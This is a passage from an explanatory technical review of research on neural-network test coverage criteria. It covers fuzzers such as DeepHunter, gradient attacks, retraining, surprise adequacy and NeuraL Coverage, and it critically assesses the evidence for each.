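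These 20 correlations are also suspiciously close together. With only 60 subsets, an estimated correlation is typically off by about 0.12. Their average is 0.31, and if that were the true value everywhere, about a third of the estimates should fall below 0.19 or above 0.43, but none do. The coverage correlations vary much more, as you would expect from random subsets. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone treats 30 out of 30 as settled.

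The comparison may also favour diversity because the diversity score and the fault groups are both computed from VGG-16 features. Images spread widely over VGG-16's feature space are likely to fall into more groups in that space, whatever the network under test does. To test for this, the researchers grouped all the test images, whether classified correctly or not, and checked whether subsets that reached more of these groups also revealed more faults. They found no significant positive correlation in any of eight cases. This helps, but a more direct check would compute diversity with a different classifier and see whether it still correlates with the number of faults revealed.

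Finally, diversity's advantage over coverage depends on counting groups of failures, or faults, rather than individual failures. The preprint of *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* mentions preliminary experiments in which neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the plain misclassification rate. The researchers suspect that many redundant failures obscured the results. That explanation works better for large subsets than for small ones. In a subset of 100 MNIST pictures, LeNet-5 misclassifies about 12. If its 85 estimated faults were equally common, those 12 failures would usually belong to about 11 different faults, so counting faults would give nearly the same result as counting failures. Yet diversity had a correlation of 0.34 with the number of faults at that size. If some faults are much more common than others, that could explain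 some of the difference.

### How different were the suites?

Usman and colleagues found that coverage does respond to diversity when the differences are large enough. Their 800-digit suites contained digits from one, two, three, five, seven or all ten classes. For 11 of the 14 criteria and settings, the suite with all ten classes scored highest. The other three gave every suite the same score. Neuron coverage at threshold 0 was always 100%, and sign-sign and sign-value coverage were always 0%.

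The network's accuracy was 97.0% on the suite with one class and 96.6% on the suite with ten, or about 24 failures and 27. Coverage rose on most criteria while the number of failures stayed almost the same. The failures in the ten-class suite probably had more varied causes, but the experiment didn't sort them by cause. Usman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that many structural criteria are insensitive to functional diversity and to defects. For diversity, that conclusion is harsher than the result of 11 out of 14 suggests.

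The diversity study compared geometric diversity with coverage and found the opposite pattern, with only 13 significant positive correlations in 175 cases. The two results are compatible because the study's subsets were random samples from test sets in which every class is well represented. If ten classes are equally common, the chance that 100 random pictures miss at least one of them is about 1 in 4,000. All 60 subsets in a comparison would almost certainly include every class, so they would differ from one another much less than a suite of only 3s differs from a suite of all ten digits.

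The scores can also be close together for other reasons. With 1,000 slices, KMNC can't exceed 10% for any subset of 100 pictures. When 60 subsets have nearly the same coverage, their ranking depends on small chance differences, and a real relationship between coverage and faults would be hard to see. The natural-input results therefore apply to choosing between ordinary random samples of the same size. They don't rule out that a very low score could be a sign of a badly unbalanced suite, such as one with only daytime roads.

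## Does seeking coverage produce better tests or better models?

A tool can use coverage as a goal as well as a measurement, by altering inputs and keeping the ones that raise the coverage score. DeepXplore did this, and it found fewer disagreements between networks with the coverage goal than without it. Later researchers tried the idea with other tools and on more networks. Some asked whether tests made for coverage find more failures, and others asked whether further training on those tests improves a network.

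### Coverage as a guide for a fuzzer

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Measuring coverage can make it much faster. Suppose a program checks the first three bytes of a file one after another and crashes only if all three have particular values. A random file has a 1 in 256³ (about 17 million) chance of causing the crash. But when a file has the right first byte, the program enters a branch that no earlier file reached. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps that file and alters it further, so it can find the correct bytes one at a time. If each try gives a random value to one of the three bytes, the fuzzer needs 768 tries on average for each byte, or about 2,300 in total.

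A fuzzer for neural networks uses much the same loop:

1. Choose a seed from a queue of inputs that the network handles correctly.
2. Mutate it, for example by making a picture brighter or rotating it slightly.
3. Run the network on the mutated input and compare the answer with the seed's label. If they differ, save the input as a failure.
4. If the input raises the coverage score, add it to the queue so that later rounds can mutate it again.
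5. Go back to step 1 until the time runs out.

DeepHunter, a 2019 tool from a team that included several of the DeepGauge researchers, works like this on image classifiers. It can apply nine kinds of change to an image, which *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) divides into two groups. Four change pixel values directly, by altering contrast or brightness, adding noise, or editing individual pixels. The other five shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur the image, which attacks such as PGD can't do by following gradients.

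The seed's label serves as the oracle, so nobody has to label the new pictures. This works only if the change preserves the picture's meaning. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a fuzzer has to limit how far it rotates digits.

The file example also shows why the method might work less well on networks. Each new branch in that example is a step towards the crash, because the program can reach the faulty line only through those branches. A newly activated neuron has no such connection to a wrong answer. On the two-neuron network from earlier, a fuzzer that starts at (1, 0) reaches full neuron coverage (NC) at threshold 0 as soon as it tries an input with x₂ above 0. After that, it adds nothing to its queue and mutates the same few inputs at random. With a finer criterion such as KMNC, the queue would keep growing for longer, but the fuzzer would keep any input that reached a new slice of a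 neuron's range, whether or not that slice lay near the failure.

TensorFuzz, by Augustus Odena and Ian Goodfellow, seeks coverage without counting neurons. It keeps an input if the network's activations are far enough from all those it has already recorded. According to *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Dong, Liu and colleagues, Odena and Goodfellow also found that a few inputs are enough for high scores on DeepGauge criteria such as NBC. DeepTest, by a team that included two of DeepXplore's researchers, tests steering networks. It uses NC to guide changes to the road image, such as rotating or shifting it, and its oracle is the rule that a small change to the image should not greatly change the steering angle.

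### Solving for one neuron at a time

A fuzzer changes an input and then checks which neurons the change activated, whereas DeepConcolic picks a requirement that no test has met yet, such as activating a particular neuron, and searches for an input that meets it. The name combines "concrete" and "symbolic" because the tool starts from an actual input and then solves equations that describe the network around it. One of its methods uses the linear programs that Sun and colleagues used for sign-sign coverage.

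Each round starts with an unmet requirement and an existing test. The tool computes a new input that is close to the test and should meet the requirement, then discards it if it is too far from the original. An optional filter also discards inputs that look unlike anything in the training data. If the network classifies the remaining input differently from the original, the tool reports it as an adversarial example.

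Berthier and colleagues report a run on the classifier for small pictures of clothing. Starting from one picture, the run made 100 attempts in under a minute, each changing as few pixels as possible. NC rose from 36.5% to 56.9%, or about 5,500 more of the 26,916 neurons in the layers included. The run produced 92 tests, four of them adversarial.

Most of those tests are the same picture with the brightness of a few pixels changed. The first one changed a single pixel and covered 126 more neurons. So NC went up by 20 percentage points while the suite still contained only one item of clothing, which means the score is weak evidence of how the network handles other clothes. The run also had no control that made 100 random pixel changes and counted the adversarial examples they produced.

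Linear programming is slower. In a second run, which took up to 15 minutes, DeepConcolic used it on the first layer alone. All ten attempts succeeded, together covering 75 more of 21,632 neurons, but they found no adversarial examples. DeepConcolic can also search with gradients, which according to the tutorial should find adversarial examples more often.

### Adding coverage to an attack

To measure the effect of seeking coverage, researchers need to run the same method with and without it. Harel-Canada and colleagues did this with two gradient attacks, PGD and CW. They added a regulariser, which is an extra term in the quantity that the attack optimises. With the extra term, CW looks for the change δ to a picture x that makes this total as small as possible:

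total(δ) = α · L(x + δ) + size(δ) + λ · (sum over the chosen layers of D)

L is low when the network misclassifies the altered picture, size(δ) is the largest change to any pixel, and α and λ are weights. D measures how unevenly activation is spread over a layer. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the layer's activations and a perfectly even distribution:

D = sum over neurons of p · ln(p × m)

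Here p is a neuron's share of the layer's total activation and m is the number of neurons. Lowering D tends to raise NC. For example, if four neurons have shares of 80%, 10%, 10% and 0%, D is 0.75, and only one neuron is active at a threshold of 0.2 after DeepXplore's scaling. If the shares change to 50%, 25%, 25% and 0%, D falls to 0.35 and three neurons are active.

Neuron coverage (NC) doesn't always rise. At a threshold of 0.2, it rose by an average of 17% of its starting value across the eight networks, but at a threshold of 0.75 it fell by an average of 16% on one version of Nvidia's steering network.

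The researchers generated 2,095 test suites of 100 pictures each. They varied the weight λ from 0 to 100,000, the layer that the extra term acted on, and the settings of the attacks. Four of the networks read digits, two classified CIFAR-10 photographs and two steered a car. The researchers divided the steering angles into 2-degree intervals and treated each interval as a class.

The attack succeeded less often as the weight of the extra term, λ, increased. On average, the network misclassified 65% of the altered pictures when λ was 0, 53% when it was 1, 43% when it was 1,000 and 35% when it was 100,000. Some of this drop would probably happen with any extra goal, because an attack with two goals has less freedom to meet either. But a tester who also seeks coverage still finds fewer failures.

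### What higher coverage went along with

Harel-Canada and colleagues also calculated how NC correlated with three properties of a suite:

- defect detection, the share of pictures that the network misclassified;
- naturalness, or how realistic the altered pictures looked;
- output impartiality, or how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes.

Each property has 64 results. For defect detection and impartiality, they come from eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. For naturalness, they come from four networks, because the researchers left out the digits, but there are two separate measures.

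They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7. The table gives their counts, plus the number of strong correlations in the unfavourable direction, counted from their published figures.

| Property | Strong and favourable | Strong and unfavourable | Unfavourable at any strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 | 1 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 10 | 44 |
| Output impartiality | 3 | 2 | 21 |

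The researchers' main comparison is between the second and fourth columns, for example 2 against 33 for defect detection. This makes NC look more harmful than it was, because favourable results counted only if they were strong, while unfavourable ones counted even if they were tiny or statistically insignificant. Judged by the same standard, defect detection has two strong favourable results and one strong unfavourable one. For seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold, the correlation averaged over the networks was between −0.08 and 0.10, so suites with higher NC were neither better nor much worse at finding defects.

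The two strong favourable results also come from one digit network under one attack, CW, at neighbouring thresholds. Under PGD, the same network had correlations of −0.16 and −0.10 at those thresholds, so a tester couldn't rely on the favourable results.

The evidence against NC is strongest on naturalness. The researchers used two standard measures for computer-generated pictures, both based on a separate photograph classifier. The Inception Score is high if the classifier clearly assigns each picture to one class and the pictures cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much the classifier's internal activations differ between the pictures and the originals, so a lower FID is better.

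In one pair of suites, the suite with higher NC (0.33 versus 0.29) also had a higher FID (2.96 versus 0.10) and visibly noisier pictures. But on DenseNet121, a photograph classifier, the suites that CW generated with higher NC had better Inception Scores at every threshold. More than half of the PGD results for naturalness were statistically insignificant, which the researchers attributed to PGD's tight limit on pixel changes.

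A network's mistake on an unnatural picture may not matter if the network would never receive such a picture, and if the picture is distorted enough, its old label may no longer be right. The researchers ran DeepXplore's and DeepTest's published code and found that many of the resulting road scenes were completely white but still carried the original steering angle. An oracle that uses that angle would report a failure where no correct answer exists. Neither tool's suites showed a strong favourable correlation between NC and any of the three properties, except for one DeepTest result on impartiality.

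### A suite full of eights

Output impartiality is a less familiar property. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured it with a score that ecologists use for how evenly a habitat's animals are divided among species:

evenness = −(sum over classes of p · ln p) ÷ ln(number of classes)

Here p is the share of the pictures that the network assigns to a class. Evenness is 1 if the network gives every class equally often and 0 if it always gives the same one. The idea is that a test suite should make the network produce all its possible answers, since a suite that only makes a digit classifier answer 8 leaves most of the network's behaviour untested.

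The correlations don't show that NC makes answers less even, since 39 of the 64 are positive, although mostly weak. The researchers have better evidence from an experiment on one digit classifier. They measured the NC of 100 pictures of each digit at ten thresholds and ranked the digits. On average, 8 had nearly the highest NC and 6 had the lowest. They then took 30 correctly classified pictures of each digit and altered them using the attack and the coverage term together. NC rose by about 40%, and the network classified 45% of the altered pictures as 8.

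A likely reason is that changing a picture so that the network classifies it as an 8 is an easy way to activate more neurons. The researchers also report an evenness score of 0.26 for this suite, which can't be right if 45% of the answers were 8, because the score would be about 0.30 even if all the other answers had been a single digit. The percentages show the skew towards 8 without that score. But the experiment used one network and didn't include the same attack without the coverage term, so some of the skew may come from the attack itself.

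Harel-Canada and colleagues warn about using neuron coverage as the objective when generating tests, because a naive attempt to raise it can sacrifice other things testers want. They say explicitly that they don't claim the metric is useless. They recommend searching for several goals at once, including realistic images and varied outputs. They also note that their results are correlations and don't prove causation.

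### Fuzzers against gradient attacks

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared DeepHunter with PGD, and PGD found more defects. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with more networks, nine in all, and another gradient attack, FGSM. Their four datasets were MNIST digits, CIFAR-10, SVHN house numbers, and EuroSAT satellite images, which have higher resolution than the others.

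They ran each method on the test pictures and measured the share of the new pictures that the network misclassified. This share was significantly higher for the gradient attacks (p < 0.001, meaning a difference this large would arise less than once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good).

DeepHunter might have done worse because some of its changes, such as rotation, are poor at causing errors. To check this, Yang and colleagues built one version limited to the four pixel changes and another limited to the other five, and found no significant difference between them (p = 0.45).

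This is good evidence that someone who has access to the network's weights and wants to find as many failures as possible should use gradients. It is weaker evidence about coverage, because DeepHunter picks its changes at random, and PGD would probably beat a random mutator whether or not the mutator measured coverage. A direct test would run DeepHunter twice, with the same changes and for the same amount of time, adding pictures to the queue when they raise coverage in one run and at random in the other. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Harel-Canada and colleagues did this.

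The time it takes to measure coverage matters for such a test too. Dong and colleagues spent more than 6,100 GPU hours on their study, including 4,150 on computing metrics, and the coverage criteria took the most time. A fuzzer that spends longer scoring each candidate can try fewer candidates per hour.

### Retraining on tests that raise coverage

Developers often add failing inputs, with correct labels, to the training data and retrain the network. If coverage identifies better tests, retraining on tests that raise coverage should produce a better network.

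Yan and colleagues tested this with DeepHunter, using a procedure that Yang and colleagues describe and repeat. They divided the training pictures into batches and mutated each batch in turn. After each batch, they added to the training data the mutated pictures that the network misclassified and that also raised coverage. This gave a series of growing training sets, each with at least as much coverage as the one before. They retrained the original network on each set and measured the quality of each retrained network.

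None of the quality measures improved steadily as coverage rose. These measures included the share of adversarial examples that fooled the network, its confidence in its wrong answers, and how much an attacker had to change a picture. Yan and colleagues had also found no steady improvement. But this is weak evidence that coverage doesn't help. Retraining is partly random, so a measure could improve overall and still get worse at one or two steps.

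Yang and colleagues then ran a better experiment. They retrained each network in stages, mutating the next batch of pictures and testing them on the latest version of the network. They kept only misclassified pictures, using those that raised coverage in one series and those that didn't in the other. The same mutations produced the pictures in both series, so the main difference between them is coverage.

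Retraining on the pictures that raised coverage was not significantly better on any of 11 quality measures (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). This is the most direct evidence on whether coverage helps to choose pictures for retraining, and it suggests that coverage doesn't help much, though it doesn't rule out a small benefit. The published table doesn't give the size of the differences, and one network may have been retrained on more new pictures than the other.

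### Coverage and robustness across 100 networks

For their comparison, Dong and colleagues trained 25 networks from scratch, using 14 designs for digits and 11 for CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with FGSM, JSMA and CW. For each attack, they added the successful adversarial examples to the network's training data and retrained it, which produced 75 more networks.

Proving robustness was infeasible for networks like these, so the researchers used two estimates. The CLEVER score estimates how far a picture has to change before an adversarial example can exist, so a higher score means a more robust network. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input, so a lower value is better. For simple designs, it is the product of a limit for each layer.

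They compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of network pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation between NC and the CLEVER scores was between −0.16 and −0.29. Ignoring ties, this means the network with higher NC had the lower CLEVER score in 58% to 65% of pairs. NC had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. SNAC, which counts neurons that go above their training maximum, had a weak positive correlation with CLEVER on CIFAR-10, and no other criterion had a positive one.

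Dong and colleagues scored every network for a given dataset on the same test pictures, so the differences in NC came from the networks rather than from how thoroughly each was tested. For example, the networks differed in how many neurons they had and how often those switched on. The negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that adding tests makes a network less robust. The 56 digit networks also consist of 14 designs in four versions each, so they provide less independent evidence than 56 unrelated designs would.

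In a second analysis, closer to the question, the researchers compared how much coverage rose when they added adversarial examples to the test set with how much robustness changed after retraining. If coverage identified useful training data, the networks with the largest rise in coverage should have gained the most robustness. No criterion showed a positive correlation, and one correlation, between TKNC and the CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10, was negative.

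The retraining used all the successful adversarial examples, not just those that raised coverage, so it doesn't quite test retraining for coverage. Yang and colleagues' comparison does test this, and the two studies had similar results.

Dong and colleagues did find measures that correlated with robustness. On CIFAR-10, networks whose CLEVER scores rose more also tended to gain more accuracy on ordinary pictures after retraining, and retraining tended to correct a larger share of those pictures. These correlations were moderate, between 0.4 and 0.7. They didn't appear on the digits, and results for GoogLeNet designs often went in the opposite direction.

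### Why retraining isn't like fixing a bug

Correcting a faulty line of code leaves the rest of the program unchanged, but retraining a network can change every weight, and it is designed only to reduce the average error on the training data. Dong and colleagues compare the result to a new model, because training involves a lot of randomness and offers few guarantees.

Training a network on an input it gets wrong can make it fail on an input it previously got right. For example, a network with one neuron might output "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above 1.5, with both weights equal to 1. The inputs (1, 1) and (2, 0) both give a sum of 2, so the network outputs "yes" for both, but the correct output for (1, 1) is "no". Training on (1, 1) lowers both weights by the same amount, say to 0.7. Both sums fall to 1.4, so the network now outputs "no" for both, which is correct for (1, 1) but wrong for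 (2, 0).

Weights of 0.9 and 0.5 would get both inputs right, with sums of 1.4 and 1.8. Further training could find them if (2, 0) were in the training data. If it weren't, nothing would correct the new mistake. How useful a failing test is for retraining therefore depends on the rest of the data and how the training uses it, neither of which a coverage score measures.

Yang and colleagues found this kind of damage in real networks. After retraining on generated tests, whether from DeepHunter or gradient attacks, the networks were significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures than before (p = 0.002).

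Retraining also makes the old coverage report outdated. A test that activated a neuron in the old network may not activate it in the new one, because the weights that feed the neuron have changed. Developers who use coverage as a target have to measure it again after each round of training. Yang and colleagues did this in their staged experiment, whereas the earlier procedure kept measuring coverage on the original network.

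### Failures that gradient training didn't repair

One result does favour tools like DeepHunter. Yan and colleagues found that retraining with PGD improved networks' resistance to PGD but helped little on the pictures that DeepHunter generated, and sometimes made the networks worse on them. Yang and colleagues confirmed this on a larger set of networks, where accuracy on DeepHunter's pictures was significantly lower after retraining with gradient attacks than before (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's pictures also didn't repair the failures that gradient attacks found.

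Yan and colleagues thought the reason was that DeepHunter can rotate and blur pictures, while PGD can only adjust pixels. If so, gradient training should work better against the version of DeepHunter that makes only pixel changes. Yang and colleagues found that it didn't, and concluded that the two methods find different defects even when they use the same kind of change.

So a developer who tests only with PGD will miss failures that DeepHunter would find, even though PGD finds more in total. It is less clear whether coverage explains this difference. A change in contrast moves many pixels together, and may move them further than PGD's limit of 8 or 16 brightness levels out of 255 on the colour pictures. Gradient-based adversarial training within that limit wouldn't prepare a network for such a change, whether a fuzzer chose the picture for its coverage or at random. The simplest explanation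 is that networks need training on each kind of change they will face, and DeepHunter's range of changes would supply that without a coverage score.

Running DeepHunter with its coverage rule off would test this explanation. If the random version found the same kinds of failure in the same time, testers could drop the coverage measurement and keep the mutations. The result might also depend on the criterion. These studies tested image networks with criteria proposed between 2017 and 2019, so they can't show how well a fuzzer would do with a later measure such as NeuraL Coverage (NLC), or on a language model.

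## Do criteria based on distributions do better?

The criteria in those studies mostly count neurons that pass a threshold or reach some part of their range. These counts don't measure how far an activation is from any that the training data produced, or how the neurons in a layer vary together. Since 2018, researchers have proposed criteria that measure one or both. Some did much better than neuron coverage (NC) in their designers' experiments, but other researchers dispute whether those experiments were fair.

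### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, start from the idea that a network is more likely to err on inputs unlike its training data. Surprise adequacy measures how far an input's activations lie from those seen on the training data. To compute it, they run the training data through the network and record each input's activation trace, the list of activations in a chosen layer. They then compare a new input's trace with the recorded ones in one of two ways.

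Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how common similar traces were in training. Think of each training trace as a point, and place a small bell-shaped bump K on every point. The average height of the bumps at the new trace is the estimated density there:

density(x) = (sum over training inputs t of K(a(x) − a(t))) ÷ (number of training inputs)

LSA(x) = −log density(x)

Here a(x) is the activation trace of x. An input with a density of 0.01 has an LSA of 4.6, and one with a density of 0.0001 has an LSA of 9.2. For classifiers, the researchers use only the training inputs that the network puts in the same class as x, because a picture may be ordinary for a digit but unusual for a 7.

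Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) compares two distances. Let t₁ be the training input closest to x among those in the same predicted class, and let t₂ be the training input closest to t₁ in any other class. Then:

DSA(x) = (distance from a(x) to a(t₁)) ÷ (distance from a(t₁) to a(t₂))

If x is 2 units from t₁, and t₁ is 8 units from t₂, the DSA is 0.25. An input 6 units from the same t₁ would have a DSA of 0.75. DSA needs class boundaries, so it doesn't suit a network that outputs a steering angle.

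Surprise is a good way to detect adversarial examples. The researchers trained simple detectors on surprise values and measured them by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random adversarial example higher than a random ordinary picture. The best results were 100% on MNIST digits and 94.53% on CIFAR-10 photographs. But detecting that an input is unusual doesn't show whether the network gets it wrong, which is what a tester wants to know.

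Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, point out that results can depend heavily on the choice of layer. In one example from the original work, the best layer gave an ROC-AUC of 0.99 and another layer of the same network gave 0.82. DSA is also slow to compute because it compares every test with every training input, which takes 600 million distances for 10,000 test digits and 60,000 training digits. Weiss and colleagues released a version that gives the same values in up to 97% less time. They also found that surprise can be highly sensitive to the randomness of training, so retraining the same design on the same data may change which tests look surprising.

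### Cutting surprise into buckets

Surprise adequacy gives a number for each input. To score a whole test suite, Kim, Feldt and Yoo choose an upper bound U, divide the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets, and count the buckets that the tests reach:

Surprise coverage = (buckets that at least one test falls into) ÷ n

Suppose four tests have DSA values of 0.25, 0.75, 1.9 and 5. With U = 2 and four buckets, the first three tests fall into different buckets and the fourth is out of range, so coverage is 3/4. With U = 8 and four buckets, the first three tests fall into the same bucket and the fourth falls into another, so coverage is 2/4.

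The upper bound U is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising. The researchers give the example of a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs, which would be very surprising but useless as a test. Nothing in the network determines where U should be, so the tester has to choose it, and that choice affects the percentage.

Each test also falls into only one bucket, so covering 1,000 buckets takes at least 1,000 tests, whereas a single test can cover thousands of neurons under neuron coverage.

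The evidence that surprise coverage finds a network's faults on natural images is weak, since *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* found no consistent correlation between either version of surprise coverage and faults.

### Combinations of learned features

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) lists several later criteria. Causal coverage uses statistical independence tests to find which neurons influence one another, then measures how much of this influence the tests exercise. LidSA refines surprise adequacy by keeping only the neurons that contribute most to the output. Input distribution coverage, by Swaroopa Dola, Matthew Dwyer and Mary Lou Soffa, does not use the tested network's neurons. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a separate model that learns to compress each picture into a few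 numbers and rebuild it from them. The score is the share of combinations of these numbers that the tests reach. Kim and colleagues report that this score correlates strongly with fault detection.

A similar criterion from the University of Minnesota shows how this works in detail. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, compress each picture into d numbers and cut the range of each number into k sections, so that every section holds the same share of the training data. Their manifold combination coverage is:

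MCC(T) = (combinations of sections that the tests reach) ÷ kᵈ

In their illustration, d is 2 and k is 10, which gives 100 combinations. A small suite of digits reaches 34 of them. The researchers deliberately left out the 2s and 6s, which left empty regions on the map. The VAE can also turn an empty combination back into a picture, so the tester can see what kind of input to add. NC has nothing comparable, because knowing which neuron is uncovered gives the tester little idea of what picture to look for.

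The score depends only on the pictures, so it stays the same when developers retrain the network. Byun and colleagues contrast this with NC at a threshold of 0, where a single input can bring coverage to almost 100% on a network with sigmoid neurons, because their outputs are always positive. The drawback is that two networks tested on the same pictures always get the same score, even if one of them is much worse. The compressing model can also be far larger than the network it helps to test. The VAEs in these experiments had 13 to 38 million parameters, while the tested networks had fewer than a million.

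The researchers compared test suites of up to 10,000 inputs, choosing each input because it raised a particular score. The table gives the share of failures for suites chosen at random, by DSA-based surprise coverage, and by the finer of two versions of MCC.

| Task and network | Random | Surprise coverage | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ResNet-32 | 11.0% | 26.6% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 11.2% | 17.8% | 11.6% |
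| Steering, ResNet-32 | 17.1% | not applicable | 40.0% |

Surprise coverage did better here than in the diversity study, perhaps because Byun and colleagues mixed artificially corrupted pictures into the digit and photograph tests. Choosing surprising pictures would tend to pick out the corrupted ones, which networks often get wrong. MCC helped only on the steering task, where the test roads differed from the training roads.

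Ranking the inputs by the network's uncertainty and testing the most uncertain first, without any coverage score, beat all of these. It raised the failure share to 40.9%, 43.3% and 55.7% on the three networks in the table. Combining the ranking with any coverage criterion lowered that share. MCC did better at keeping suites balanced. On the steering task, its suites matched the mix of steering angles in the training data more closely than random suites did, scoring about 0.8 against 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

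### NeuraL Coverage

Yuanyuan Yuan, Qi Pang and Shuai Wang presented NeuraL Coverage (NLC) in 2023. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, they argue that neurons in a layer work together, so a criterion should treat the layer as the basic unit. They list eight requirements for a good criterion:

1. It uses each neuron's output as a continuous number, without sorting outputs into "on" and "off" or into slices.
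2. It measures how neurons in a layer vary together.
3. It captures how the layer's outputs are distributed.
4. It takes into account which regions of the outputs are dense and which are sparse, because unusual behaviour lies in the sparse ones.
5. It can use information from the training data.
6. Software can compute it with matrix operations, which graphics cards do quickly.
7. Adding a new test costs little, however many tests came before.
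8. It has no settings for the user to choose.

The researchers checked 12 earlier criteria against this list, and none met all eight requirements. NLC meets them all, but its designers also wrote the list, so this isn't evidence that it works better. The last three requirements are about convenience. The list doesn't include a requirement that a suite with a higher score should find more faults, which the researchers tested separately.

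NLC measures how much a layer's outputs spread out over the tests. For a single neuron it uses the variance, and for two neurons it uses the covariance:

cov(i, j) = average over the tests of (output of i − mean output of i) × (output of j − mean output of j)

The covariance is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall when the other rises, and equal to the variance if i and j are the same neuron. For a layer with m neurons, these values form a table with m rows and m columns, called the covariance matrix. NLC adds up their absolute values, divides by the number of entries, and sums over the layers:

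NLC = sum over layers of [(sum over all i and j of |cov(i, j)|) ÷ m²]

The two-neuron network from earlier illustrates this. It adds its two hidden activations and subtracts 1.5, and it fails on the input (1, 1), where the result is positive. The table treats the output as a layer with one neuron.

| Tests | Hidden layer | Output layer | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
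| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| (0, 0), (1, 1) | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| all four corners | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Adding the failing input to the first suite raises NLC because the output changes, even though the hidden layer's score falls. NC was already at 100%, so it couldn't rise. But the suite with all four corners scores half as much as the suite with two of them. Extra tests near the average reduce the variance, even if they are worth running.

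The researchers knew that the variance can fall, so they count a new test only if it raises the score. They take a score that has stopped rising as a sign that the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour.

### What the NLC experiments found

The researchers first checked whether NLC gives more varied test suites higher scores. For each image classifier, they compared three suites: the ordinary test pictures, a suite of the same size made by adding faint random noise to 100 of those pictures, and a suite made the same way but ten times as large. They expected the ordinary pictures to score highest and the smaller noisy suite lowest. For the ResNet50 classifier on CIFAR-10, the table shows how much each suite raised the scores above the level the training data had reached.

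| Criterion | 10,000 test pictures | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 2.15% | 4.54% | 2.52% |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 8.52% | 28.37% | 26.96% |
| DSA-based surprise coverage, buckets of 0.1 | 146 | 426 | 307 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Only NLC ranked the test suites in the expected order for every network in the study, including a text classifier and an image generator. The earlier criteria mostly gave the highest score to the suite with the most inputs, even though its pictures were copies of the same 100 pictures.

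The variance formula alone probably doesn't explain this success, since a hundred random pictures usually have about the same variance as the 10,000 they came from. The update rule may matter more, because a suite with many different pictures has more chances to include an extreme one that raises the score.

The next experiment used adversarial examples made from the training pictures. On ResNet50, NLC rose by 1.0 for the ordinary test pictures, 2.4 for examples from the CW attack and 22.9 for examples from PGD. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC), strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) and DSA-based surprise coverage were also higher for the adversarial examples. NC rose less for the adversarial examples than for the ordinary pictures.

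To check whether these criteria respond to failures or just to altered pictures, the researchers added adversarial noise to 1,000 test pictures without changing the network's answers. DeepGauge's experiments lacked this control. NBC and SNAC were sometimes higher for this harmless set than for all 10,000 ordinary pictures, and surprise coverage was higher on all three networks with PGD noise. NLC was always lower for the harmless set. On ResNet50, the harmless set raised NLC by 0.20 with PGD noise and 0.13 with CW noise, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary pictures. A stricter control would have compared the harmless set with an equal number of adversarial examples, altered by the same amount.

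The last experiment used each criterion to guide a fuzzer. Starting from 1,000 test pictures, the fuzzer changed contrast or brightness, moved or rotated the picture, blurred it or altered its texture. It tried up to 50 changes to a picture and kept the first that raised the criterion's score. The run ended after 10,000 rounds or six hours. A baseline kept every random change. The table shows the results for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. A lower FID means more natural pictures.

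| Guide | Pictures kept | Misclassified | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 10,000 | 47% | 185.6 |
| NC | 1,817 | 59% | 176.6 |
| TKNP | 9,380 | 64% | 170.2 |
| NBC | 10 | 80% | 415.0 |
| NLC | 10,000 | 87% | 167.9 |

On ImageNet photographs, the network misclassified 99.8% of the pictures that NLC kept, compared with 64% for random changes, and its wrong answers covered 732 classes versus 595. KMNC kept no pictures on either dataset.

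This is the best evidence in favour of coverage as a guide, and it comes close to the direct test that the DeepHunter studies lacked, but it has two gaps. First, the random run also skipped a check that limited how much a change could alter a picture. Larger changes usually cause more errors, so skipping it probably doesn't explain why the random run found fewer errors, but it may explain why its pictures were less natural. Second, the guided runs could reject up to 49 candidates for each picture they kept, and the published figures don't give the number of failures per picture tried.

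### A score that can fall

The 2026 review accepts that the fuzzing experiment was well designed but objects to almost everything else about NLC. Two of the review's five authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, introduced surprise adequacy, a rival criterion that NLC had outperformed. The review's main objection is mathematical, so readers can check it themselves.

They argue that a coverage criterion needs three properties. Monotonicity means adding a test never lowers the score. Order independence means the order in which tests run doesn't affect the score. Boundedness means the score has a known maximum, so testers can tell how much remains to cover.

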